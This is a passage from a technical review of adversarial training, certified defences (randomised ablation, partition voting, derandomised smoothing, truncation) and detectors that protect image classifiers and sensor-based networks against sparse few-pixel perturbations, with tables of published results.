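*Adversarial training* looks for the weights that minimise

the average over training images of [the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause]

The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Finding the largest loss exactly is impractical, so each training step runs an attack on a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to run again each time because the weights have changed. With a 20-step attack, training takes roughly 20 times as much computation as usual.

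Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks this way on their own Sparse-PGD attack. Their method *sAT* uses the plain procedure, while *sTRADES* uses a variant that rewards accuracy on the unaltered image and separately penalises any difference between the predictions for that image and the attacked one. They compared these networks with published ones trained on other attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 20 changed pixels in the last two columns. The last column comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which tested some of the same networks with GRS on 2,000 images.

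| Training | Unaltered images | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| L-infinity attacks | 87.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| L2 attacks | 90.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| L1 attacks | 80.7 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Sparse attacks, sAT | 84.5 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Sparse attacks, sTRADES | 89.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

All the networks except the ordinary one share an architecture, but they differ in other ways, such as the use of extra training images. It still makes sense that a network withstands sparse attacks better the closer its training limit is to a limit on the number of pixels.

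Two linear models show why the measure of perturbation size matters. One puts a weight of 1 on a single input, and the other puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1, so random noise of a given L2 size typically affects both models equally. Moving every input by 8/255 in its harmful direction lowers the first model's margin by 0.03 and the second's by 0.31. Moving one weighted input by 0.5 in its harmful direction lowers the first model's margin by 0.5 and the second's by 0.05. If both margins are 0.2, the first model withstands only the first attack, and the second model withstands only the second.

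Training on L-infinity attacks would favour the first model, and training on one-input attacks would favour the second. To succeed, training on both kinds would have to shrink the weights rather than just redistribute them, or find larger margins, which may reduce accuracy.

### Whether dense attack training helps against sparse attacks

Two findings seem to conflict. Modas trained a CIFAR-10 network on L-infinity attacks and found that SparseFool still fooled it on every image. He concluded that robustness to dense perturbations is largely separate from robustness to sparse ones. But Duhme and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks change far more of the image, and concluded that such training works particularly well against sparse attacks.

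Modas trained networks only on L-infinity attacks. Duhme and colleagues limited the ℓp size of each training attack (p = 1 gives L1 and p = 2 gives L2) and drew p at random between 1 and 2. Their training therefore included attacks close to L1, which should help more against sparse perturbations than training on L-infinity attacks.

The studies also measured different things. SparseFool is designed to change few pixels, so its success shows that few are enough. The attacks Duhme and colleagues used limit the ℓp size of the change but aren't designed to keep the number of changed pixels small. For each network and each p, they set the limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. A network that resists attacks needs a larger limit. Because no value in an image can change by more than 1, an attack has to spread its changes over more values to use up a larger ℓ1 limit. An attack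 that changes most of the image therefore doesn't show that changing a few pixels would have failed. Shirian and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks on ordinary networks could spread their changes widely with almost no loss of success.

Modas's own results also show some protection. The median share of changed pixels rose from 1.27 to 2.44 percent, or from about 13 pixels to 25. Stronger attacks need fewer pixels but show a similar pattern. The next table gives robust accuracy in percent under an earlier version of GRS. Its L2 network differs from the one in the previous table.

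| Pixels changed | Ordinary | L-infinity attacks | L2 attacks | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22.5 | 32.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | not tested | 9.5 | 14.3 | 45.9 |
| 20 | not tested | 4.3 | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| 30 | not tested | 0.4 | 0.5 | 19.7 |

Training on L-infinity attacks looks like a substantial defence when the attacker can change five pixels, but almost worthless when the attacker can change 20. The findings don't really conflict, because training on dense attacks raises the number of pixels an attacker needs, but that number stays small. It is still unclear how well the networks of Duhme and colleagues would do under a strict pixel limit, since the study measures the shape of the attacks, not accuracy under a fixed limit. The L1 row of the first table suggests that they would do better than networks trained on L-infinity attacks and worse than those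 trained with sAT.

Duhme and colleagues come closest to training against several measures of perturbation size at once, but their range of p excludes both L-infinity attacks and attacks with a strict limit on the number of pixels changed. In the linear example, training against these two kinds of attack moves the weights in opposite directions.

### Training on sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu train with a weaker attack than they test with, running 20 steps per image instead of 10,000. To compensate, they let the attack change more pixels in training than in testing, 120 instead of 20 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. Sparse-RS is no use for training because it achieves very little in 20 steps.

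The method also works on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 200 of 50,176 pixels changed, a network trained with sAT was still 61.2 percent accurate, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. On traffic signs, with 600 pixels changed, the accuracies were 85.4 and 0.3 percent. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly suffered in either case, and on the ImageNet subset it rose from 83.0 to 86.2 percent, though with 500 test images that could be chance.

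These robust accuracies are upper bounds, and the one for sTRADES is too high. Under GRS and the ensemble together, the network still classified 56.3 percent of images correctly. But Zhong and Liu attacked what appears to be the same network by changing two squares of 3 by 3 pixels, and it classified only 46.7 percent correctly. Two such squares cover at most 18 pixels, so these perturbations are within the 20-pixel limit. If the network is the same, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most about 47 percent, and all the attacks that could change pixels anywhere missed many perturbations that a more restricted attack found.

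One reason may be that an attacker can search the possible positions of squares more easily. There are about 400,000 ways to place two squares in a 32 by 32 image, but about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. The network may also have learned to discount isolated odd pixels, which wouldn't help against a solid block. A single 5 by 5 square cut its accuracy to 26.7 percent. Networks trained on squares of the right size did much better, with 72.3 percent accuracy against the two small squares and 55.9 percent against the large one. Protection therefore depends on how the changed pixels are arranged as well as how many there are, and someone who expects stickers or dead sensor rows would do better to train on those shapes.

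### Why sparse attack training is hard to speed up

Using a one-step attack makes this training take less computation, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that it reduced robust accuracy at 20 pixels from 36.2 to 0.0 percent for sAT and from 61.7 to 31.0 percent for sTRADES. In this failure, called *catastrophic overfitting*, the network learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones.

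The fast sAT network correctly classified 90.4 percent of images under the one-step attack but only 77.5 percent of unaltered images. The attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the network has probably learned to read the label from the changed pixels.

In training on L2 and L-infinity attacks, this kind of collapse comes from perturbations of the wrong magnitude. To test whether that was the problem here, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down to between 10 and 80 percent of full strength. Accuracy never fell below 69 percent, whereas the ensemble reduced it to zero. The ensemble's successful perturbations also changed quite different pixels, so the one-step attack was choosing the wrong ones. Existing remedies that correct the magnitude therefore helped little. Letting the training attack change 120 pixels improved its choice of pixels somewhat, but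 accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 32.5 percent.

Sparse attacks also make training less stable. A tiny change in the weights can switch the most harmful perturbation from one set of pixels to another, which makes the training signal jump. Two 20-pixel perturbations with no pixels in common can be 11 apart in L2 distance, compared with at most 1 under the usual L2 limit of 0.5 and at most 3.5 under the usual L-infinity limit. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on the jump that grows with this distance. They smooth the loss by replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones and by using the sTRADES loss. This prevented the collapse and closed much of the gap to 20-step training.

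### Random and targeted training data compared

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues directly compare random and targeted training data. Their network models a flow governed by Burgers' equation. It takes the flow's state at 64 points and predicts the state a short time later. The perturbation is a smooth bump. Differential evolution chooses its centre and height, which can range from −0.3 to 0.3.

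The bump spans about 20 of the 64 grid points, so this experiment doesn't test attacks that change only a few inputs. The solver recomputes the correct answer for every altered input, in both the training data and the tests. The network therefore learns how the flow responds to a bump, whereas image classifiers learn to give the same answer despite the change.

Every method was limited to 600 simulations. The targeted method starts with 50 and adds 20 per round, some ordinary and the rest aimed at weaknesses the attack has just exposed. The denoising network first compresses the 64 inputs through a layer of 32 units, reconstructs them, and blends the result with the original inputs. The table gives errors in percent.

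| Training data and network | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 3.27 | 12.15 | 8.88 |
| 60 percent with random bumps | 3.97 | 4.53 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary data, denoising network | 2.59 | 2.64 | 0.05 |
| Targeted data | 1.69 | 1.74 | 0.05 |
| Targeted data, denoising network | 1.21 | 0.83 | −0.38 |

Training on random bumps alone removed about 94 percent of the extra error that the attack caused. Under attack, the network trained on random bumps still had an error of 4.53 percent, compared with 1.74 percent for the network trained on targeted data. Most of that gap is also there without an attack, because the network trained on random bumps was less accurate overall.

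The difference in general accuracy may be due to the amount of training. The networks with fixed data apparently trained for 200 passes through 600 examples. The network trained with the targeted method had 200 passes at first, then 100 more after each of about 28 rounds. If each round continued from the previous weights, that network processed about eight times as many examples. Training the random-bump network for equally long would show how much of the advantage comes from the targeting.

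It is also unclear how the denoising network achieves its results. Roy and colleagues believe it filters out the perturbation, but the extra layer probably helps in some other way. The largest bumps are 30 to 60 percent as high as the peak of a typical input, so they change the correct answer considerably. A network that removed them would give the answer for the original flow and be wrong by much more than 2.64 percent.

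The 0.83 percent in the last row is odd too. The attack can choose a bump of height zero, so the error under attack should be at least the 1.21 percent found on ordinary inputs. Either the two figures come from different test cases, or the search didn't find the largest error. All the results come from single runs, and the training data and the final test used the same kind of attack.

Random bumps probably did so well because they have only 64 possible centres, so 360 bumps give each centre between five and six on average. Random sparse perturbations are much less likely to include the most damaging one. S-DeepONet, for example, was most vulnerable at its last three heat-flux readings. If each of the 1,236 training cases had random changes to three of the 102 inputs, the chance that any of them changed exactly those three would be under 1 percent. Targeted data should have their greatest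 advantage on a problem like this, and Roy and colleagues name the heat exchanger as a natural next test.

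## Limiting how much any few inputs can change the output

Training on random or targeted perturbations doesn't guarantee that a network will withstand a stronger attack. Other defences limit how much any small set of inputs can influence the output, whatever values an attacker gives them. Most come with a certificate. The 32-pattern output that Roy and colleagues recommend doesn't limit the effect of an input, so it is not a defence of this kind.

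### Why Gaussian smoothing fits sparse changes badly

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the network's answer with a vote. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, no perturbation within a certain L2 radius can change the result of this vote. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certificates, gives the radius:

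r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If p₂ = 1 − p₁, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which is the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues. They assumed a flat boundary, but for the vote the radius is guaranteed whatever the boundary's shape.

The radius is measured in L2 distance, and turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73. Suppose the defender classifies 100,000 noisy copies and all of them get the same label. With 99.9 percent confidence, the true share of that class is then above 99.993 percent, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Covering one pixel therefore requires a σ of at least 0.45. Covering five requires about 1.02, so the noise's standard deviation on each colour value would exceed the full range from black to white, and a network is unlikely to recognise much in such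 an image.

Most of this protection is also unnecessary for a defender concerned only with sparse changes. An L2 radius large enough to cover any change to five pixels also covers changing all 3,072 values in a small colour image by about 18 brightness steps each. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that certificates designed for L0 were substantially better than ones converted from L2.

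### Voting over random subsets of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed pixels instead of adding noise. The defender makes many copies of the image, keeping a random subset of k pixels in each and marking the rest as missing. A network trained on such copies classifies each one, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

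Suppose the image has 1,024 pixels, each copy keeps 75, and an attacker has changed 5. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed pixels is

(949/1,024) × (948/1,023) × (947/1,022) × (946/1,021) × (945/1,020) ≈ 0.683

So the attack leaves about 68 percent of the copies unchanged, and the network classifies them as before. Only the classifications of the other 32 percent can change, so the winning class's share of the votes falls by at most 32 percentage points. A class that wins more than about 82 percent of the votes therefore keeps its majority, whichever five pixels the attacker changes and whatever colours they get.

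The defender can't classify every possible copy, so they estimate the share from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to bound its share, so each certificate holds with 95 percent confidence. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where the same kind of network without ablation is 93.0 percent accurate. The last column is the largest certificate any image could get, because more than half of the copies must contain no changed pixel.

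| Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certificate, in pixels | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 13 |
| 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 6 |
| 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |

Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate, but changed pixels then appear in more copies. With 100 or more pixels kept, the median image already has the largest certificate possible for that number, so a better network wouldn't improve the median. With 25 pixels kept, the limit is much higher, but the network makes too many mistakes to get near it.

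On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave 61.0 percent accuracy, compared with about 76 percent for an unprotected network, and the median certificate was 16 pixels. On MNIST, the median certificate was 8 pixels, and a black-box attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Levine and Feizi tried only that attack, on 275 images, so the smallest successful attack on the median image probably changes well over 8 pixels but well under 31.

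Levine and Feizi's method, which marks the removed pixels as missing, gives larger certificates on MNIST than one that replaces them with random values, where the network has no way to distinguish real pixels from noise. The median certificate was 8 pixels with marking and 4 with random values. For images of ImageNet size, they calculate that a copy with pixels marked as missing carries more than twice as much information about the original, even with slightly fewer pixels kept.

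### Voting over fixed groups of inputs

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups and train a separate small network on each, a method they call *feature partition aggregation*. Each network casts one vote. A changed pixel belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the certified number of changed pixels is half the gap, rounded down. If 115 networks cast 50 votes for "cat" and 23 for "dog", an attacker who changes 13 pixels can at most narrow the count to 37 against 36, and "cat" still wins.

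Votes for other classes have no effect here. To use them, Hammoudeh and Lowd added a run-off in which every network chooses between the two leading classes. This raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 to 13 pixels. Randomised ablation reached a median of 7 pixels in its original version and 10 with a tighter analysis.

| CIFAR-10 | Partition voting | Randomised ablation, tighter analysis |
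|---|---|---|
| Median certificate | 13 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Accuracy at that certificate | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy at a median of 10 pixels | 75.0% | 64.7% |
| Network evaluations per certificate | 115 | 100,000 |
| Time per certificate | 0.007 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The guarantee needs no sampling, so it holds with certainty. It also covers tampering with the training data, as long as the attacker controls the same few inputs throughout. That could matter in a plant where someone has been falsifying one sensor for months. The method mainly adds training time, which was about ten times as long as for ablation on one machine.

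With 115 groups, each network receives only about nine of the 1,024 pixels. Combining their votes still gives a surprising 62 percent accuracy on ten classes, which shows that much of the information in a photograph is repeated elsewhere in it.

With 180 groups, partition voting certified 41.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images against any 24 changed pixels. Zhong and Liu's network trained on sparse attacks with their plain procedure, sAT, classified only about 35 percent correctly when *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked it with 20 pixels. Partition voting's proven lower bound on accuracy under attack is therefore higher than the measured upper bound for sAT, even with more pixels changed. However, partition voting may not beat the stronger sTRADES network, and it is far less accurate than both trained networks on unaltered images.

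Median certificates show only part of this trade-off. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), which compares another certified classifier with randomised ablation, points out that the median reflects only a small part of the curve of certified accuracy against the number of changed pixels. A defender who expects three changed pixels should compare methods at three, where the ranking may differ from the ranking by median.

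A certificate is also useful after deployment, when the defender doesn't know whether someone has altered an incoming image. If that image has a certificate of 13 pixels and an attacker changed at most 13, the model would have given the original image the same answer, so if the answer is wrong, the attack didn't cause the mistake.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to use it less. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces some smoothing certificates with proxies that take less computation, and keeps a statistical guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution of the data. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs, not for each one. That seems reasonable for random faults, but an attacker might be able to look for the inputs on which the proxy is wrong.

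### Patches of known shape

A defender who knows that the changed pixels form one small patch can get a much stronger guarantee. Derandomised smoothing, which *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes, keeps a block or a band of the image in each copy instead of scattered pixels. In an image 32 pixels wide, a band of 4 columns overlaps a 5-by-5 patch in (5 + 4 − 1)/32 = 25 percent of positions, so a class needs just over 75 percent of the votes for a certificate. If each copy instead kept 128 random pixels, the same number as in a band, about 97 percent of the copies would contain at least one of the patch's 25 pixels, and no certificate would be possible. There are only 32 bands, so the defender can classify them all instead of sampling.

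The guarantee from derandomised smoothing depends on the assumed shape of the perturbed region. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, it certified 57.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 by 5 square. For rectangles of 24 pixels, the share ranged from zero to 72.7 percent, depending on their height and width. Partition voting certified 41.6 percent whatever the shape, and would do the same for 24 scattered pixels. *Filtered-ViT* makes a similar objection for medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

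### Checking an ordinary network exactly

Unlike voting, which changes the classifier, a verifier tries to prove that an existing network keeps its answer under every permitted change. There are about 9 trillion ways to choose five pixels from 1,024, and each choice allows infinitely many colours, so verifiers use bounds that cover many perturbations at once.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, improved these bounds. For a linear function, the worst-case change from altering k inputs is the sum of the k largest effects that single inputs can have. If the three largest effects are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, altering three inputs can change the output by at most 0.8. A simpler relaxation, based on a set shaped like an L1 ball, gives a bound of 1.5, three times the largest effect, even though the set has almost the same volume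 as the exact convex hull in high dimensions. Verifiers apply linear bounds like these layer by layer, so a looser bound in an early layer can make a proof fail.

The tighter bounds made CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks, between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, which were fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A verifier would be of little use for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network if the attacker can change five pixels. Attacks already succeed on about 94 percent of the network's images, so those images cannot be proved robust.

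### Truncation and medians

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up these contributions. If an attacker can give one input any value, that input's contribution can outweigh all the others, so a single change is enough to defeat any linear classifier. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, remove this weakness with *truncation*. They sort the contributions, discard the k largest and the k smallest, and add up the rest.

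For example, the nine contributions 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.1 add up to 0.8. If an attacker replaces the first with −50, the ordinary sum drops to −49.5. With k = 1, truncation discards the −50 and one of the 0.2s, leaving a sum of 0.3, so the sign stays positive. The classifier has to discard from both ends because the attacker could push the sum in either direction.

Delgosha and colleagues prove that if an attacker changes at most k inputs, the truncated sum differs from the original full sum by at most 8k times the largest original contribution. This bound does not depend on the values the attacker chooses. Truncation therefore works best when no single input contributes much. If a few inputs contribute too much, their method first drops those that would do more harm than good under attack, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

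*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) analyzes how many changes a classifier can withstand when it has d independent noisy readings, each giving a little information about which of two classes is correct. As d grows, truncation makes the attack harmless if the number of readings the attacker can change is well below √d, but no classifier does better than guessing if that number is well above √d.

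Each reading reveals little about the class, so an attacker needs to change only about √d of the d readings to make one class look like the other. For the task to stay equally hard as d grows, the average reading can differ between the classes by only about 1/√d. The distributions of readings in the two classes then overlap almost completely, and the attacker can remove the remaining difference by changing a share of about 1/√d of the readings. With Gaussian noise and 10,000 readings, the attacker needs to change about 80 of them in a task where the best classifier errs 16 percent of the time without an attack.

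These results apply to very large d and leave out constant factors. For 3,072 inputs with perfectly even evidence and one change, the 2021 paper's upper bound on the error is about 81 percent, which is worse than guessing. The theory also assumes that inputs are independent, which pixels are not. It therefore explains why truncation should work but does not certify an image classifier.

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) comes closer to a usable network. It combines truncation with adversarial training and proves near-optimal robustness for artificial data in which each of two classes follows a bell curve. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a neural network that truncates the sums in its first layer only. This limits how much a changed pixel can alter each sum, but later layers may amplify the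 remaining change.

A median takes truncation as far as it can go, discarding everything except the middle value. It would suit the heat-flux readings of Roy and colleagues, which always follow half a sine wave. Dividing a reading by the height of a standard half sine at the same position gives an estimate of the wave's height. Leaving out the two ends, where the flux is close to zero, gives 98 estimates that all agree. Their median stays exactly right until an attacker has changed 49 readings. A network that received only this median would be safe from false values in the last three readings, which were enough to break S-DeepONet, but it would also receive no information about any real departure from the sine shape.

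A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated extreme pixels. An attacker who knows about the filter can change five of the nine pixels in a neighbourhood and control its median.

### Why the inputs must be redundant

These methods work only if the unchanged inputs carry enough information to determine the right answer. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies two examples with different right answers, even after any k inputs in either are changed. If the examples differed in at most 2k inputs, an attacker could change half of those inputs in the first example to match the second, and the other half in the second to match the first. Both would become the same altered example, and the classifier's single answer would be wrong for at least one of them. The two examples must therefore differ in more than 2k inputs, which is also the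 condition for an error-correcting code to repair k errors.

Photographs of cats and dogs meet this condition easily because they differ in almost every pixel. The heat exchanger doesn't meet it, because two operating conditions can differ only in inlet velocity, which can't be inferred from the other 101 inputs. Partition voting would fail there because all groups but one would lack the velocity, and truncation would discard the only reading that distinguishes the two cases.

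The remedy is to add redundant sensors. With three velocity sensors, two operating conditions differ in at least three inputs, and the median reading stays accurate even if one sensor is wrong. With only two, an operator can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. The sensors also have to fail independently. If one compromised unit supplies ten inputs, a partition should put all ten in the same group, just as it keeps the three channels of a pixel together.

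The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the networks must also use the redundancy. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that splitting the inputs destroys any information that lies in their combination. If a label depends on whether two inputs agree, neither is any use alone. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so groups that spread their pixels evenly across the image did better than random groups, by up to 15.6 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tables of data usually have less redundancy. The median certificate was 4 features for predicting temperatures from 128 features and 3 for predicting house prices from 352, compared with 1 for ablation in both cases.

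### Spreading sensitivity evenly

Training the network to spread its sensitivity evenly across inputs, which raises the effective perturbation dimension d_eff, may limit sparse attacks that exploit a few sensitive inputs. But it also makes small changes to every input more harmful, as the earlier comparison of two linear models showed.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the exact limits for a linear classifier with margin m and weights w. The prediction survives every perturbation with an L2 size below m/|w| and every perturbation with an L-infinity size below m divided by the sum of the absolute weights. From the definition of d_eff,

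sum of absolute weights = |w| × √d_eff

At a fixed weight length |w|, quadrupling d_eff halves the L-infinity limit and leaves the L2 limit unchanged. The paper, as its title suggests, favours sparse representations, which is nearly the opposite of spreading weight across many inputs.

The next table shows how far four attacks can lower the margin of a linear model with |w| = 1 whose sensitivity is spread equally over 1, 30, 400 or 3,072 inputs.

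| Attack | 1 input | 30 inputs | 400 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input moved by 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Twenty inputs moved by 1 each | 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Every input moved by 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| Best perturbation of L2 size 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an attacker can change twenty inputs by the full range, spreading the sensitivity over 30 inputs lets them change the output almost four times as much as leaving it all on one, because they can now use twenty inputs instead of one. The effect returns to its original size only when the sensitivity is spread over 400 inputs, which is 20². In general, protecting against k full changes requires spreading the sensitivity over more than k² inputs. The heat-exchanger networks have only 102 inputs, so if an attacker can change ten of them, even perfectly equal sensitivity would reduce the effect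 by only about 1 percent in a linear model.

Raising d_eff also doesn't guarantee a lower maximum sensitivity, as the earlier example with a d_eff of 769 showed. A designer worried about single faults would do better to limit the maximum sensitivity directly, and only where other inputs can supply the same information.

### Detecting sparse attacks

A detector flags suspicious inputs without changing the network. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. It measures how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch and how they vary when small Gaussian noise is added to each image. A permutation test, which reshuffles the two sets many times to see how large a difference chance would produce, keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

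On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged nearly every batch of 50 images in which Sparse-PGD had changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per image, but every image in those batches was a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues used only PGD, a dense attack, to test batches that mixed clean and attacked images. In those tests, the detection rate fell to 90 percent when 30 of the 50 images were clean, and to 35 percent when 40 were. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer and submits one altered image with 49 clean ones would probably go unnoticed.

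They also tested an attack designed to fool the network while keeping the detector's score low. The detection rate fell from 100 to 82 percent with batches of 10 but stayed at 100 percent with batches of 30 or more. This attack was also dense, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Nobody has yet reported testing the detector against a sparse attack designed to evade it.

The spread of the features, used alone, was also nearly perfect against Sparse-PGD and was the better measure in mostly clean batches, but it was easier to evade. Its detection rate with ten images dropped from 100 to 19 percent against the informed dense attack. A sparse attacker could use the search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* and accept only pixel swaps that lower the margin without raising the detector's score. The network has so many vulnerable sets of pixels that some may well go undetected.

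False alarms could also be a burden. A service that receives a million images a day would test 20,000 batches of 50, and about 1,000 clean batches would set off the alarm. The test also responds to any shift in the data, even a harmless one such as a change of camera.

Some patch detectors have provable guarantees. *MRCert* (2026) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right label despite a patch, from certified detection, which guarantees only that the system flags the altered image. According to the paper, detection based on masking parts of the image gives no guarantee after deployment. An operator then can't tell from a high certified score on a test set whether a new image is safe.

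### Which defence answers which threat

The choice depends mostly on how many inputs can change, whether they lie together, and whether other inputs repeat what they say.

| Threat | Defence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor that measures something no other input reveals | Three independent sensors and their median | Two false sensors defeat it |
| A few false readings among many that overlap | Median, truncation or partition voting | Real local deviations may get lost |
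| A few scattered pixels of any colour, when proof matters | Partition voting, or randomised ablation if there is time to train only one network | Accuracy of roughly 60 to 80 percent on CIFAR-10 |
| The same pixels, when ordinary accuracy matters more | Training on sparse attacks | A stronger attack may break it |
| One patch of known size and shape | Derandomised smoothing | Other shapes or a second patch can void the guarantee |
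| Small changes to every pixel | Gaussian smoothing, or training on dense attacks | Weak against a few large changes |
| Random noise of a known kind | Training on that noise | May not carry over to other kinds of noise |
| Many altered queries in a short time | Batch detection | Misses rare attacks, and untested against informed sparse ones |
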